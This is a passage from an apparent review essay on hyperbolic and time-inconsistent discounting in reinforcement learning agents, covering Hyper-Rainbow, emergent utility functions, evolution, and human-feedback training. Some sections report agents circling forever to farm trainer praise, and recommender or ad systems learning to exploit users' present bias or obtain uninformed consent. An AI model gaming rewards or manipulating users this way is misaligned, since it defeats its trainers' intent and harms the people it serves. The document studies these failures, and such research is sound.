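Fedus and colleagues first tried the method in Pathworld, a simple environment where the agent chooses one of several paths and follows it to the end. The fourth path takes 16 steps and gives a reward of 4, the fifth takes 25 and gives a reward of 5, and so on. In each episode the environment draws a hidden hazard rate from Sozou's exponential distribution, with a mean of 0.05, and the agent may die on the way. The agent trained without this hazard but discounted hyperbolically, and the researchers compared its estimates with each path's true value when the hazard was present.

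With k = 0.05, the hyperbolic agent's estimates had a mean squared error of 0.002, compared with at least 0.566 for agents with a single exponential discount factor. For example, the fourth path is worth 4/(1 + 0.05 × 16) = 2.22 under hyperbolic discounting. An agent with δ = 0.975 would value it at 2.67, though that agent still chose the right path.

The advantage shrinks or disappears if the agent is wrong about the danger. With k at half its true value, the hyperbolic agent's error was 0.814, higher than the best exponential agent's. When the hazard rate came from a uniform distribution with the same mean, the hyperbolic agent's error was 0.235, slightly below the 0.266 of the agent with δ = 0.975.

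The researchers then added their method to Rainbow, a strong reinforcement learner for Atari video games. The resulting agent, Hyper-Rainbow, beat Rainbow on 14 of 19 randomly chosen games. To find out why, they built a third agent, Multi-Rainbow, which also learned Q-values for many discount factors but used only one exponential factor to choose its actions. They found no significant difference in performance between Multi-Rainbow and Hyper-Rainbow.

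So the improvement seems to have come from learning over many horizons, not from choosing actions hyperbolically. Predicting rewards over several horizons probably helps the network form a better representation of the game. Fedus and colleagues did not find the result very surprising, because these games contain little of the uncertain danger that would make hyperbolic choices useful. But combining the extra learning with Rainbow's way of selecting past experiences to learn from hurt performance on four of the ten games they examined.

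### What does the combined agent expect of itself?

Neither experiment tested for preference reversals. The agent makes only one decision per episode in Pathworld, so it has no opportunity to change its mind. In the Atari games it makes thousands, but the researchers compared scores and didn't check whether the agent's later actions matched its earlier plans.

The design still makes reversals possible. Hyper-Rainbow's policy depends on the situation in the game and not on how long the agent has survived, so the agent restarts the same discount curve at every step.

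Suppose we add a second decision to Pathworld. After 20 steps, the agent can stop and collect 10 or go on for another 20 steps to collect 18. At the start, with k = 0.05, stopping is worth 10/2 = 5 and going on is worth 18/3 = 6, so the agent plans to go on. If it restarts the discount curve at step 20, going on is worth 18/2 = 9, less than the 10 it gets for stopping, so it stops. But surviving 20 steps should have halved its expected hazard rate to 0.025, which makes going on worth 18/1.5 = 12. By restarting the curve, the agent gives up 2 units of expected reward.

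It is less obvious how the agent expects its later selves to behave. Fedus and colleagues derive their formula for Q-values that all describe the same policy, but they propose to learn these values with standard Q-learning, which computes each one as if the agent will go on to do whatever is best under that value's own discount factor.

This can make the agent value the future more highly than any plan it could follow. In Miller and Yampolskiy's example, estimates with δ below 8/15 assume that the agent will take the 16 on Tuesday, and those with a higher δ assume that it will wait for the 30. Averaging over all factors, the agent values Tuesday's choice at about 10.8 on Monday. But by Monday's hyperbolic weights, the 16 is worth 8 and the 30 is worth 10. The agent would therefore refuse a guaranteed 10.5 on Monday and then take the 16 on Tuesday. Even a naive agent would avoid this mistake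 and accept the 10.5, because it would value the choice at 10, the worth of its best single plan.

If all the estimates were instead based on what the combined agent will actually do, which is take the 16, waiting would be worth 8 on Monday, and the agent would accept an offer of 9, as a sophisticated agent does. So the same hyperbolic curve can produce quite different behaviour, depending on how the agent learns its Q-values.

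### Giving the policy a clock

Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting*, let the agent's policy depend on both its situation and the elapsed time. The agent updates its survival probabilities as time passes, so it is time-consistent.

The continuous-time formulation also has a version for discrete steps, a Bellman equation in which S(t + 1)/S(t), the probability of surviving the next step, replaces the constant factor δ. The continuous version is solved by training a neural network that takes the state and the time as inputs. Training measures how far the network's values are from satisfying the equation at randomly chosen points and reduces that error. This method requires a known model of the environment.

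The weights of the plain hyperbolic curve shrink so slowly that an endless stream of equal rewards has an infinite total value. Fedus and colleagues avoid this by considering only episodes with a finite total. Schultheis and colleagues instead use steeper curves of the form 1/(1 + t/b)^a, with a greater than 1.

In one of their simulations, an agent can spend its income for an immediate reward or invest it to earn interest. It begins with an expected hazard rate of 3, which falls to 1 after two units of time. At first it spends, because it may not survive to collect the interest, and later it invests. In another simulation, the agent moves along a line with a small reward nearby on the right and a larger one far away on the left. It goes to the small reward, stays there for a while, then leaves for the large one.

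Schultheis and colleagues call these switches preference reversals, and they criticize the fixed policy of Fedus and colleagues for being unable to represent them. But they use the term differently from Strotz and Ainslie. The agent could have described both switches in advance, because it always meant to spend first and invest later, and it never abandons a plan. Both switches are also towards patience, whereas a person who spends the Christmas savings in summer switches towards impatience.

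### Discount factors that change with age

The agent in *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting* discounts exponentially at every step, but by a factor that depends on its age. If the factor falls, the agent may plan to wait for the later reward but then take the sooner one, as in the earlier switch from 0.9 to 0.5.

If the factor rises, the reversal goes the other way. Suppose the agent can have 100 at step 3 or 110 at step 4. With a factor of 0.75, it plans to take the 100, since 0.75 × 110 is 82.5. If the factor has risen to 0.95 by step 3, the 110 is worth 104.5 and the agent waits.

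The agent in this model accounts for how its discount factor will change. In one example, the factor is 0.1 at the first step and 0.8 afterwards. The first self would prefer to stay where it is, but it predicts that the next self would move somewhere that gives no reward at first. It therefore takes a different action, which gives a reward of 4 immediately and 3 at every later step.

Changing the discount factor during training is a separate matter. Schultheis and colleagues, for example, start with a very short-sighted agent and gradually make it more farsighted, because this helps the network reach the right solution. The finished agent has only the final discount function. Such a schedule could cause reversals if the agent were carrying out long plans while still being trained.

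### Work in 2026

*Beyond the Bellman Recursion* (Ko and Huh, 2026) sorts discounting rules by two properties. A rule is multiplicative if the weight on Monday of a reward due Wednesday equals the weight on Monday of a reward due Tuesday times the weight on Tuesday of a reward due Wednesday. A rule is time-homogeneous if its weights depend only on the delay before the reward. Under mild conditions, a rule with both properties must be exponential, in line with Strotz's result.

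The table applies this classification to the agents discussed so far. Each formula gives the weight that an agent at time s places on a reward received at time t.

| Agent | Weight | Multiplicative | Time-homogeneous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, constant factor | δ^(t − s) | Yes | Yes |
| Hyperbolic, updates on survival | (1 + ks)/(1 + kt) | Yes | No |
| Hyperbolic, restarts the curve | 1/(1 + k(t − s)) | No | Yes |
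| Exponential, factor g(s) changes with age | g(s)^(t − s) | No | No |

If all weights are positive and the present always has a weight of 1, discounting is multiplicative exactly when it meets Lattimore and Hutter's condition for consistency. The agents in the first two rows therefore keep to their plans, but the other two may not. The Bellman equation still works for the agent that updates, but its policy has to depend on time.

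In *Decoupling Time and Risk*, Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026) apply this point to the method of Fedus and colleagues. They call the 2019 agent time-inconsistent because it uses the same policy throughout, although the best policy by its initial weights changes with time. Their own version also learns over many horizons, but its policy depends on time. They report that it learned faster and earned higher returns in a simple environment, and performed better on Atari games. These results suggest that making the policy time-dependent is useful, but higher scores alone do not show that the older agent was reversing its preferences.

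Under the formula of Fedus and colleagues, the agent should use its clock to multiply the weight of each exponential Q-value by δ^m after m steps, where δ is that Q-value's discount factor. The farsighted estimates then gradually come to dominate. With k = 1, all factors count equally at first. One step later, each factor counts in proportion to its size, and the average weight of a reward one step away rises from 1/2 to 2/3, as it does for the agent that updates on having survived Monday. The combined values are correct only if the estimates all still describe the same future behaviour.

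Other researchers keep the restarting curve and look for a policy that no later self would want to change. Ko and Huh do this without a Bellman equation. Their method simulates many possible futures from the moment of decision, calculates how a small change in the situation would affect the discounted total, and uses that to choose an action. *Time-Inconsistent MDPs with Entropy Regularization* (2026) studies when such policies exist and how an agent could compute them by repeatedly improving a policy.

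## Would a utility function that nobody designed be time-inconsistent?

Miller and Yampolskiy think that a machine's utility function could emerge unpredictably from its code rather than be designed, and that it would then almost certainly be time-inconsistent. They argue that almost every discount function other than the exponential makes an agent inconsistent, and that an unplanned process has no particular tendency to produce the exponential one. They also point out that an agent can be rational without discounting exponentially. Economists require only that its preferences be complete and transitive, and a hyperbolic discounter's preferences can be both.

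### Counting discount functions

Miller and Yampolskiy cite two earlier works for the first premise but do not explain how to count utility functions. There are infinitely many consistent functions and infinitely many inconsistent ones, so "almost all" has no meaning without a measure, a rule for what share of the total each group makes up.

Under one natural measure, an agent with sliding discounting and randomly chosen weights is almost certain to be time-inconsistent. Let w(1) and w(2) be the weights it gives to rewards one and two steps away, and treat each possible pair as a point in a square with sides of length 1. By Strotz's result, the agent can be consistent only if w(2) is the square of w(1). The points that meet this condition form a curve, which has no area, so a point chosen uniformly at random from the square has probability 0 of lying on it.

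Another measure gives the opposite answer. If a process picks δ at random and then multiplies each weight by δ to get the next, every point it produces lies on the curve. A process that generates computer code might well work like this, since repeated multiplication is a very simple way to produce a long list of weights, although the formula 1/(1 + kt) is hardly more complicated.

The dart argument also doesn't account for how close to the curve the dart lands. About 9% of the square lies within 0.05 of the curve, measured vertically. That share shrinks with more delays, but Lattimore and Hutter's bound on regret still applies, and it implies that a slight inconsistency does little harm. Even if an emergent utility function is "almost certainly" inconsistent, the inconsistency could be so small that the agent almost never changes its plan.

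### Training is not a random draw

The second premise fits badly with how programmers train machines. Fedus and colleagues note that reinforcement learning typically includes an exponential discount factor in the problem definition. Tannira and Bettencourt add in *Why wait?* (2026) that researchers mostly choose this factor for computational convenience. Like exponential discounting, adding up the rewards in an episode without discounting is time-consistent.

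Even when programmers leave the choice of discounting to an automatic search, they usually let it vary only the size of the discount factor. The method in *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning* (2018) can adjust the factor while the agent is learning. *Deep Reinforcement Learning using Genetic Algorithm for Parameter Optimization* (2019) describes a search that evolves combinations of six settings, including the discount factor. A review, *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (2024), also lists the discount factor among the parameters that evolutionary methods tune. Such a search can make an agent more or less patient, but the discount curve remains exponential.

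Miller and Yampolskiy could reply that a machine need not end up pursuing the objective its programmers trained it on. Training acts on behaviour, so it cannot distinguish between two internal utility functions that lead to the same actions on every training task. But it does tend to correct preference reversals that make an agent score lower on the training objective. For example, if that objective discounts by a factor of 0.99 per day, an agent that takes 16 on Tuesday instead of 30 on Wednesday gives up 29.7 for 16. Training has nothing to correct if the tasks never bring out a reversal, as with most of the hyperbolic rules that Lamont and colleagues tested.

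### Goals without a delay in them

The count also assumes sliding discounting, because Miller and Yampolskiy write the machine's utility as a sum over periods in which "now" is always period zero. But if the goal that emerges is for a certain lake to be clean in 2100, the machine ranks its plans by how clean the lake would be in that year, and the ranking is the same on Monday as on Tuesday. It puts all its weight on one fixed date, and fixed-date weights are always consistent. A machine that maximizes the number of paperclips that exist at the end of time has no reason to reverse its preferences either.

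However, sliding discounting is a reasonable assumption for some machines. An agent that weighs rewards by their delay, but keeps no record of how long it has been running, can only measure delays from the present. Hyper-Rainbow, the Atari player from the previous section, restarts its discount curve for this reason. The counting argument is therefore most convincing for an agent of this kind that also never lost anything by a reversal during training.

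Such an agent might still choose consistently between sums of money and show its inconsistency in how it spends them. Miller and Yampolskiy observe that anyone who can borrow and lend at a fixed interest rate will discount money exponentially. At 10% a day, 30 on Wednesday is worth about 27 on Tuesday, so even an agent desperate to spend on Tuesday should choose the 30 over any smaller sum than 27 on Tuesday, and borrow against it.

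### Caring about future well-being

Galperti and Strulovici (2013), in *The Logical Consistency of Time Inconsistency*, give a reason to expect inconsistency that doesn't depend on counting. They distinguish an agent's momentary utility in a period from its well-being, which also reflects what it expects later. Suppose someone wins a trip to Hawaii that starts in two weeks. In the standard model, the trip already raises their well-being a week before departure. Galperti and Strulovici argue that someone who really cares about the future should care about well-being in every later week, including the week spent looking forward to the trip.

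An agent with three periods to live shows what follows from this. Suppose it gives its well-being in the next period a weight of 1/2 and its well-being in the period after that a weight of 1/4. If u stands for momentary utility and W for well-being, then

W₃ = u₃

W₂ = u₂ + ½W₃ = u₂ + ½u₃

W₁ = u₁ + ½W₂ + ¼W₃ = u₁ + ½u₂ + ½u₃.

In period 2 the agent can have 16 immediately or 30 in period 3. In period 1 it values these options at 8 and 15, so it plans to wait. But in period 2 it values them at 16 and 15, so it takes the 16.

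The reversal happens because the agent counts the 30 twice in period 1. It cares directly about its well-being in period 3, and it also cares about its well-being in period 2, which depends on period 3. In period 2, it counts the 30 only once. If the agent gave no direct weight to period 3, the last line would be u₁ + ½u₂ + ¼u₃. This is exponential discounting with δ = 0.5, so there would be no reversal.

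Galperti and Strulovici prove that an agent whose preferences stay the same from one period to the next is time-consistent exactly when its well-being depends only on what it consumes now and on its well-being in the next period, and rises with the latter. If two futures give the agent equal well-being tomorrow, it will be indifferent between them tomorrow, so consistency requires it to be indifferent today. The future can therefore affect the agent's well-being today only through its well-being tomorrow. They compare this with a family in which the grandparents care about a child only because the child's happiness makes the parents happy.

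An agent can even discount its own future well-being exponentially and still be biased towards the present. If the weights on future well-being are α, α², α³, ..., the implied weights on momentary utility are quasi-hyperbolic, with β = 1/2 and δ = 2α. Galperti and Strulovici also multiply all future well-being by a factor γ, which they interpret as how vividly the agent imagines it. Then β = γ/(1 + γ), which is always below 1. An estimate of β = 0.7 for people corresponds to a γ of about 2.33.

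This is probably the best argument for Miller and Yampolskiy's position, because it derives inconsistency from something an agent might plausibly care about. But it applies only if the agent values its own future well-being for its own sake. A machine that maximizes a weighted sum of rewards can predict how its later selves will evaluate things without giving those evaluations any separate weight, and counting each reward only once does not seem to be a logical error. Standard reinforcement learning has this consistent structure, since the Bellman equation has no separate term for states beyond the next one.

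### Why natural selection might produce reversals

Natural selection is the only process known to have produced agents that discount without anyone designing them. But *Rationalizing Decision-Making* points out that although hyperbolic curves fit animals' choices well, this fit does not explain why animals discount as they do.

Dasgupta and Maskin's explanation uses the blackbird from the previous section, which starts by waiting for the blackberries and switches to the raspberries if neither has ripened early. As time passes, each prospect gains value because its due date is closer, and loses value because some of the chance of early ripening has gone. When the bird is indifferent between the two bushes, the gain is the same for both, but the loss is larger for the blackberries because they are the bigger prize. Their value therefore drops below that of the raspberries, and the bird switches.

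So far the bird is consistent. It becomes inconsistent because it can see roughly how much fruit there is and when it is due, but not how likely it is to ripen early. In Dasgupta and Maskin's account, selection gives the bird urges that work well for the average chance of early ripening. In a laboratory where food always arrives on schedule and nothing can steal it, a bird offered 10 units of food in four days or 12 in eight should wait for the 12. But it still has the urge to switch after four days, so it settles for the 10.

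Dasgupta and Maskin compare their account with pigeon experiments that Howard Rachlin, Leonard Green and George Ainslie pioneered in the 1970s. In simplified form, a pigeon pecked one of two keys to choose between a smaller, sooner portion of food and a larger, later one, and it could change its mind later. Pecking a third key removed the option to switch. Many of the pigeons that first chose the larger portion switched to the smaller one, while few switched the other way. Early on, few pigeons used the third key often. The birds that eventually used it regularly were mostly those that had often switched to the smaller portion. One would expect this of animals that have an urge suited to ordinary conditions and gradually learn that following it in the experiment gets them less food. But Dasgupta and Maskin acknowledge that this leaves unexplained why evolution didn't give animals a way to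 turn the urge off.

The explanation also depends on the kind of uncertainty a species faces. If only the sooner reward has any chance of arriving early during some period, the later reward becomes relatively more attractive once that period ends. Dasgupta and Maskin accept that some species may hardly reverse their preferences.

If they are right, selection favoured behaviour that worked well in familiar conditions, rather than choosing a discount function at random, and the inconsistency appeared when conditions changed. The same could happen to a machine that learns when to give up waiting in one environment and then operates in another where delays follow a different pattern. This prediction is narrower than Miller and Yampolskiy's, and it depends on the training environment rather than on how many discount functions there are.

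### Selection can also favour consistency

Biologists have another theory of discounting, in which selection favours consistent agents. In life-history theory, which explains how organisms divide their lives between growth and reproduction, an organism should discount future offspring at a rate equal to population growth plus mortality. Offspring that arrive later make up a smaller share of a growing population, and the parent may die before having them. Tannira and Bettencourt use this theory to show that an agent should wait as long as the reward's growth rate exceeds the discount rate, then take the reward.

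If mortality is constant, this is exponential discounting. If mortality changes with age, the organism's patience changes too, but it keeps to its plans, like the agent in the previous section that updates on its own survival. An observer could mistake a consistent organism for an inconsistent one. Suppose an organism has a constant discount rate of 5% a year and a reward grows in proportion to the reward's age. The best plan is to wait until year 20, when the reward's growth rate has fallen to 5%. The organism then switches from waiting to taking the reward, as it planned. A weakness of the theory is that mortality alone predicts discount rates 10 to 100 times smaller than those researchers have measured in people and animals. Tannira and Bettencourt suggest that much of the difference may come from other costs of waiting.

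One such cost is lost time. *The value of initiating a pursuit in temporal decision-making* shows that an agent that maximizes its reward per unit of time appears to discount hyperbolically. If the gap between opportunities lasts T days and the agent earns nothing during it, a reward r that takes t days to obtain is worth r/(1 + t/T) to the agent. When T is one day, this is the curve Miller and Yampolskiy use.

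Whether an agent that maximizes payoff per unit of time reverses its preferences depends on how it treats time already spent. Suppose every round begins with an idle day, after which the agent can get 16 one day later or 30 two days later. Always taking the 16 earns 8 a day and always waiting for the 30 earns 10, so the agent plans to wait. When the idle day ends, an agent that restarts its calculation compares 16/1 with 30/2 and takes the 16, which reduces its average to 8. An agent that uses the long-run average waits, because the extra day brings 14 more and a day is worth only 10. Dasgupta and Maskin acknowledge that maximizing payoff per unit of time could explain reversals, but in this example the reversal comes from restarting the calculation, not from the goal itself.

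A third possibility is that discounting is a side effect of the limits of natural selection. Villmoare, Klein and colleagues (2024), in *Evolutionary origins of temporal discounting*, simulated a population of up to 500 organisms over 5,000 generations, with a nearby fitness peak and a more distant one. When the distant peak was twice as far away, it had to be about 1.5 to 2.5 times as high for the population to reach it reliably. When it was three or four times as far away, it sometimes had to be 20 times as high. If the distant peak could also disappear at random, the population often failed to reach it at any height. They conclude that selection has difficulty producing behaviour whose benefits come far in the future. But the simulated organisms never choose between delayed rewards. "Time" in the model is distance along a range of possible traits, so the simulation produces no preference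 reversals and no discount function to test for consistency.

### Discount functions learned by machines

The most direct test of Miller and Yampolskiy's claim would be to let artificial agents evolve with any discount function and then check whether they reverse their preferences. No such experiment has been found. The closest work is a method that learns how to weight rewards during training.

*Beyond Exponentially Discounted Sum* (Wang, Ye and Liu, 2019) trains a second neural network alongside the agent. After each attempt at a task, this network takes the whole attempt as input and assigns a weight to the reward at each step. The agent updates its policy using the weighted total. The method then adjusts the second network so that these updates better improve the agent's ordinary, exponentially discounted return.

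In a maze where the agent received a reward at the exit and a tiny penalty at every other step, almost all the learned weight went to the final step, a pattern that looked neither exponential nor hyperbolic. An exponential discount factor of 0.99 had spread the weight almost equally over the route. The agent learned much faster with the new weights because the value of the exit reward reached the early steps almost undiminished. On Atari games, the method helped most where rewards came late. Where rewards were frequent, it improved performance in some games and reduced it in others.

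These weights are attached to particular steps, not to delays, so a reward keeps its weight as the agent approaches it. They are therefore closer to fixed-date discounting than to sliding discounting, and would not by themselves cause a reversal. However, Wang and colleagues built that property into their formula, and the network calculates the weights only after an attempt is over, so the agent cannot use them to plan ahead. The exponential return also remains the standard of success throughout. The experiment shows which weights speed up learning in one maze, but provides little evidence about what an agent would come to want if nobody chose a standard for it.

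A method from animal research could measure how an evolved agent discounts. *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations* applied it to a simulated learner that the researchers had built. They fixed two rewards and the delay of one, then varied the other delay until the agent chose both equally often over 300 trials. Repeating this for different fixed delays gives a line relating the two delays. Its slope is 1 if the agent discounts exponentially and equals the ratio of the two rewards if it discounts hyperbolically. The researchers found the hyperbolic slope. But the line only shows whether the agent's choices are stationary, so a test of consistency would also need to repeat the offer once the sooner reward is available.

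## How much human time-inconsistency reaches the data that machines learn from?

Miller and Yampolskiy consider human preferences as a third origin for a machine's utility function, and the machine could inherit people's time-inconsistency from them. Whether this happens depends on how many people actually reverse their choices and whether those reversals show up in the data that machines learn from. A record of a single choice looks the same whether the person planned that choice or broke a plan to make it.

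### How many people reverse?

Frederick and colleagues' review includes a study by Richard Thaler (1981), who asked people how much money they would want in a month, a year or ten years instead of $15 immediately. The median answers were $20, $50 and $100, which imply yearly discount rates of 345%, 120% and 19%. An exponential discounter would show the same rate each time. The hyperbolic curve 1/(1 + kt) doesn't fit all three answers either, since k would have to be 4 per year for the first, 2.3 for the second and 0.57 for the third. Green, Fristoe and Myerson (1994) offered people pairs of hypothetical rewards and added the same delay to both. As that delay grew, their preferences moved from the smaller, sooner reward to the larger, later one.

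Both results show that people's answers are not stationary, but neither study followed the same dated rewards as they came closer. Halevy did this with two groups of students. Each student made a series of choices between $100 and a sum from $99 to $110 a week later, and the point where the student switched to waiting showed how much extra money they wanted for a week's delay. In the first experiment, described earlier, students knew that they would choose again after four weeks and that a coin toss would decide which answer counted, so a cautious student might have given the same answer twice as a hedge. In the second experiment, students didn't know that they would face the same choice again five weeks later, and only their later answers determined the payment.

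| When the $100 became immediate, the student was | First experiment (117 students) | Second experiment (59 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly as willing to wait as before | 56 (48%) | 25 (42%) |
| Less willing to wait | 37 (32%) | 22 (37%) |
| More willing to wait | 24 (21%) | 12 (20%) |

About a third of the students changed in the direction that hyperbolic discounting predicts, but a fifth changed in the opposite direction. Slight randomness in students' answers would move about as many each way, and Halevy could not statistically rule out an even split in either experiment. On average, the sum that persuaded students to wait a week rose only from $104.21 to $104.92 in the first experiment and from $103.20 to $104.41 in the second, and neither rise was significant at the 5% level. If a difference of up to a dollar counts as no change, the share of students who became less willing to wait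 drops to 25% in the first experiment and 31% in the second.

Some of these students may have needed the money. In the first experiment, 25 students refused every later payment on at least one of the lists that offered $100 immediately, and Halevy suggests that such students were short of cash. They included 18 of the 37 students who became less willing to wait. Someone whose rent unexpectedly falls due in week four has learned something new, so taking the money then is not inconsistent discounting. Among the other 92 students, 19 (21%) became less willing to wait.

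A field experiment outside the classroom found similar results. In *Be patient when measuring Hyperbolic Discounting*, Janssens, Kramer and Swart (2017) asked 240 people to divide a future gift between an earlier date and a later one that paid more, and two months later asked them again about the same dates. Most people who changed their minds had given stationary answers. Random noise did not fully explain the changes, which were associated with changes in household wealth, particularly among people with less access to credit.

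Other studies that Halevy reviews give shares from 11% to 54%, but they measure different things. In one experiment, 54% of people became less impatient as both rewards moved further into the future, which is again a failure of stationarity. In another study, 11% of smokers accepted a savings account designed to commit them to quitting. Low demand for such accounts doesn't show that people are consistent, because a naive person who expects to keep every plan has no reason to want one.

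Researchers also dispute whether money is the right reward to test. Theories of discounting are about when people enjoy things, but people don't have to spend a payment on the day they receive it. Easy credit can therefore hide an inconsistency, as Miller and Yampolskiy's point about borrowing implies, while a shortage of cash can look like one. Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger found that people were inconsistent on average about when to do tedious work but consistent about when to receive money. Halevy doubts that the type of reward explains this difference, because the participants made their first decisions about work in a laboratory and their later ones online. "A third" is therefore a rough figure for choices about money, and it could be too low for work, food or entertainment, which are harder to borrow or save.

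### Clicks, purchases and viewing

A log of someone's behaviour mostly records choices made when the options were at hand. In Miller and Yampolskiy's example, a log would show that a person took 16 on Tuesday, but not that on Monday the same person planned to wait for 30. A consistent but very impatient person, with δ = 0.5, would leave an identical entry. The log therefore records the result of the first person's bias towards the present, but not the conflict between Monday's plan and Tuesday's choice.

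Some logs record both a choice and its later reversal. If a grocery website stores the orders that people place a week ahead and the changes they make on the day, a machine could detect that they order fruit in advance and swap it for chocolate. Even then, as Strack and Taubinsky showed, the customers may have switched because they learned something in the meantime, such as how hungry they are. The next section covers the harder problem of what a learner can infer about people's values from such records.

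How the machine uses the log also matters. A machine that imitates people by predicting their next choice will reproduce their reversals if its data show how far off each reward is. But a recommendation system that maximizes total clicks up to a fixed date has a time-consistent objective, since it gives every click the same weight. If its users are biased towards the present, it may still learn to exploit their inconsistency by showing them whatever they find hard to resist at that moment.

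Benthall and Shekman (2023), in *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence*, describe a similar problem with consent. A system trained to maximize total clicks on advertisements can learn to present an interface that gets users to agree to terms they don't understand, even if no designer intended it. Their example involves missing information rather than delay, but in both cases the system benefits from a human weakness that it doesn't share.

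### Rewarding an agent step by step

A person can also train a machine by rewarding it as it acts. For example, the trainer watches a simulated robot and presses one key to reward it and another to punish it. The machine learns to predict this feedback and uses the predictions as its reward function.

Knox and Stone (2012), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, noticed that earlier projects using human reward had all made their agents unusually short-sighted. According to their longer article, *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2014), the discount factor is rarely below 0.9 per step when a programmer writes the reward function. With human trainers, researchers had used factors such as 0.7 and 0.75. Knox and Stone's own method, TAMER, used a factor of 0, so the agent considered only the reward for its next action. One project had used 0.99, but its steps lasted 5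 milliseconds, so a reward one second away had a weight of about 0.13.

Knox and Stone think these agents had to be impatient because people praise more than they punish, not because their trainers were impatient. In data from two earlier experiments, 45 of 46 trainers had given more reward than punishment in total, including several whose agents were playing Tetris very badly. If the task ends when the agent reaches a goal, the praise ends too, so a farsighted agent can earn more by going round in circles than by finishing. Knox and Stone call this the positive circuits problem.

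Suppose a trainer gives a reward of 1 for every step towards the goal and −0.5 for every step away from it. An agent one step from the goal can finish and collect 1, or it can step back and forward forever and gain 0.5 on each round trip. An agent that doesn't discount will never finish. With a discount factor of 0.99, the endless round trips are worth (0.99 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.99²), or about 24.6, so the agent won't finish either. With a factor of 0.7, they are worth only about 0.39, so the agent goes to the goal. The agent finishes if its discount factor is below about 0.82.

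Knox and Stone first tested this with feedback that 19 people had already given to TAMER agents in a task called mountain car, where a car has to accelerate back and forth between two hills to reach the top of one. They took the 19 learned reward functions and trained new agents on them with different discount factors. All 19 agents with a factor of 1 ended up with the worst possible score, as did 18 of the 19 with a factor of 0.99. Yet for every reward function, the agent with a factor of 1 collected more predicted human reward per attempt than the agent with a factor of 0.

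These trainers had been teaching short-sighted agents, and they might have given different feedback to farsighted ones. Knox and Stone tested this in a second experiment, in which 42 people recruited online each trained a robot to find its way through a grid of 30 squares. The robots had randomly assigned discount factors of 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1. The higher the factor, the less often the robots succeeded. The difference between 0 and 1 was highly significant, while the difference between 0 and 0.7 was not. The trainers adapted to some extent, and most of those whose robots had factors of 0.99 or 1 punished more than they rewarded. Even so, 35 of the 42 reward functions contained at least one loop that would trap an agent with a factor of 1.

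In the 2014 article, Knox and Stone changed the task so that a robot that reached the goal went back to the start and kept earning rewards. Reaching the goal therefore no longer ended the praise. The robots then generally did well at every discount factor below 1 that Knox and Stone tested, including 0.99. The farsighted robots also seemed to learn where the goal was, rather than just a sequence of steps, which would help if their usual route became blocked. However, robots that mostly updated their estimates for nearby squares still had trouble with the trainers' generous praise.

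Steep discounting therefore compensated for a mismatch between generous trainers and tasks that end, and did not copy a human bias. Nor did it generally make the agents inconsistent, since an agent with a constant discount factor of 0.7 is impatient but keeps to its plans. TAMER's factor of 0 is a borderline case. It technically fails Lattimore and Hutter's test, because the agent is indifferent today to a reward that it will value tomorrow, but an agent with no preferences about tomorrow has no plan to abandon.

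The trainers' own discounting had little chance to enter the data, because they were judging a robot's last move, usually within half a second, rather than choosing between sooner and later rewards for themselves.

### Turning comparisons into scores

Developers of language-model assistants have relied heavily on comparisons of finished answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a rater typically reads two answers to the same request and picks the better one. Developers use many of these choices to train a reward model that scores answers, then train the assistant to write answers that score highly.

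Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, set out the usual method. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, the model assumes that a rater prefers A with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, for example, the predicted chance that the rater prefers A is 73%. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each choice is the negative logarithm of its predicted probability, which is 0.31 here if the rater picks A and 1.31 if the rater picks B. The predictions depend only on the difference between the scores, so adding 10 to every score would not change them.

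This calculation does not depend on when a benefit arrives. If two answers give different recipes for bread, the rater reads both in one sitting and gives up nothing now for a later benefit. The comparison shows which recipe looks better to the rater, but it reveals very little about the rater's discount function.

There are exceptions. If a user asks whether to save or spend a bonus, one answer may recommend saving it and the other spending it on a holiday, and the rater's own attitude to waiting could affect which they choose. In principle, a reward model could even learn a preference reversal. Asking on Monday whether to take 16 on Tuesday or 30 on Wednesday is a different request from asking on Tuesday, so the model can score waiting higher for the first request and taking the 16 higher for the second without inconsistency. But the data would contain this pattern only if raters saw pairs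 of requests like these and answered them as a hyperbolic discounter would.

### What discounting does the training step apply?

Once the reward model is finished, developers have to choose how the assistant should weigh scores over time. Knox and colleagues point out that the methods behind ChatGPT and several similar systems treated each reply as a complete task. Training maximized the score of the current reply and gave no weight to later replies in the same conversation, which amounts to a discount factor of 0 between turns. Knox and colleagues consider this choice unexplained, since a conversation is a sequence of turns and rewards are normally summed over a sequence.

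The comparisons can't show what the discount factor should have been. Each one covers a single reply, and the first reward in a sequence has a weight of 1 under any factor, so the reward model would learn the same scores whether the developers intended a factor of 0, 0.9 or 1.

A second discount factor applies within a reply. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and one common training method treats each token as a separate action. The assistant gets no reward until the last token, when it receives the score for the whole reply. With a factor of 1, that score would have the same weight whatever the reply's length. With a factor of 0.99, the score of a 200-token reply would have a weight of only about 0.13 when the assistant chose its first token, so the assistant would have some incentive to be brief. Discounting with either factor is exponential and therefore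 time-consistent, and it applies over tokens rather than days of the user's life.

Whether a discount factor of 0 between turns produces an assistant that neglects the rest of the conversation depends on what the raters considered. Suppose an assistant can guess what a user means, which is worth 7 and ends the conversation, or ask a clarifying question, which is worth 5 and leads to an answer worth 9. If the raters judge each reply by its immediate usefulness, the guess scores higher and the assistant guesses. If they consider where each reply leads, they prefer the question, because its total is 14 and the guess's is 7.

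Knox and colleagues argue that people judge in something like this second way. In their account, raters respond to regret, meaning how far a choice falls short of the best one available. The question then has a regret of 0 and the guess a regret of 7. The learned score estimates the negative of this regret, which already takes the future into account. If the best reply in every situation scores exactly 0, the best possible future always adds 0, so the discount factor doesn't affect which reply is best.

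The evidence for this interpretation comes from settings other than conversation. Earlier work by Knox and others found that regret predicted human preferences better than the sum of immediate rewards did, but the experiments in the 2023 paper used simulated preferences in small grid worlds. If the interpretation is right, the future that raters imagined shapes an assistant's behaviour. Their scores would then include any discounting they did and any mistakes they made about what would happen next.

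### Rating before and after the consequences

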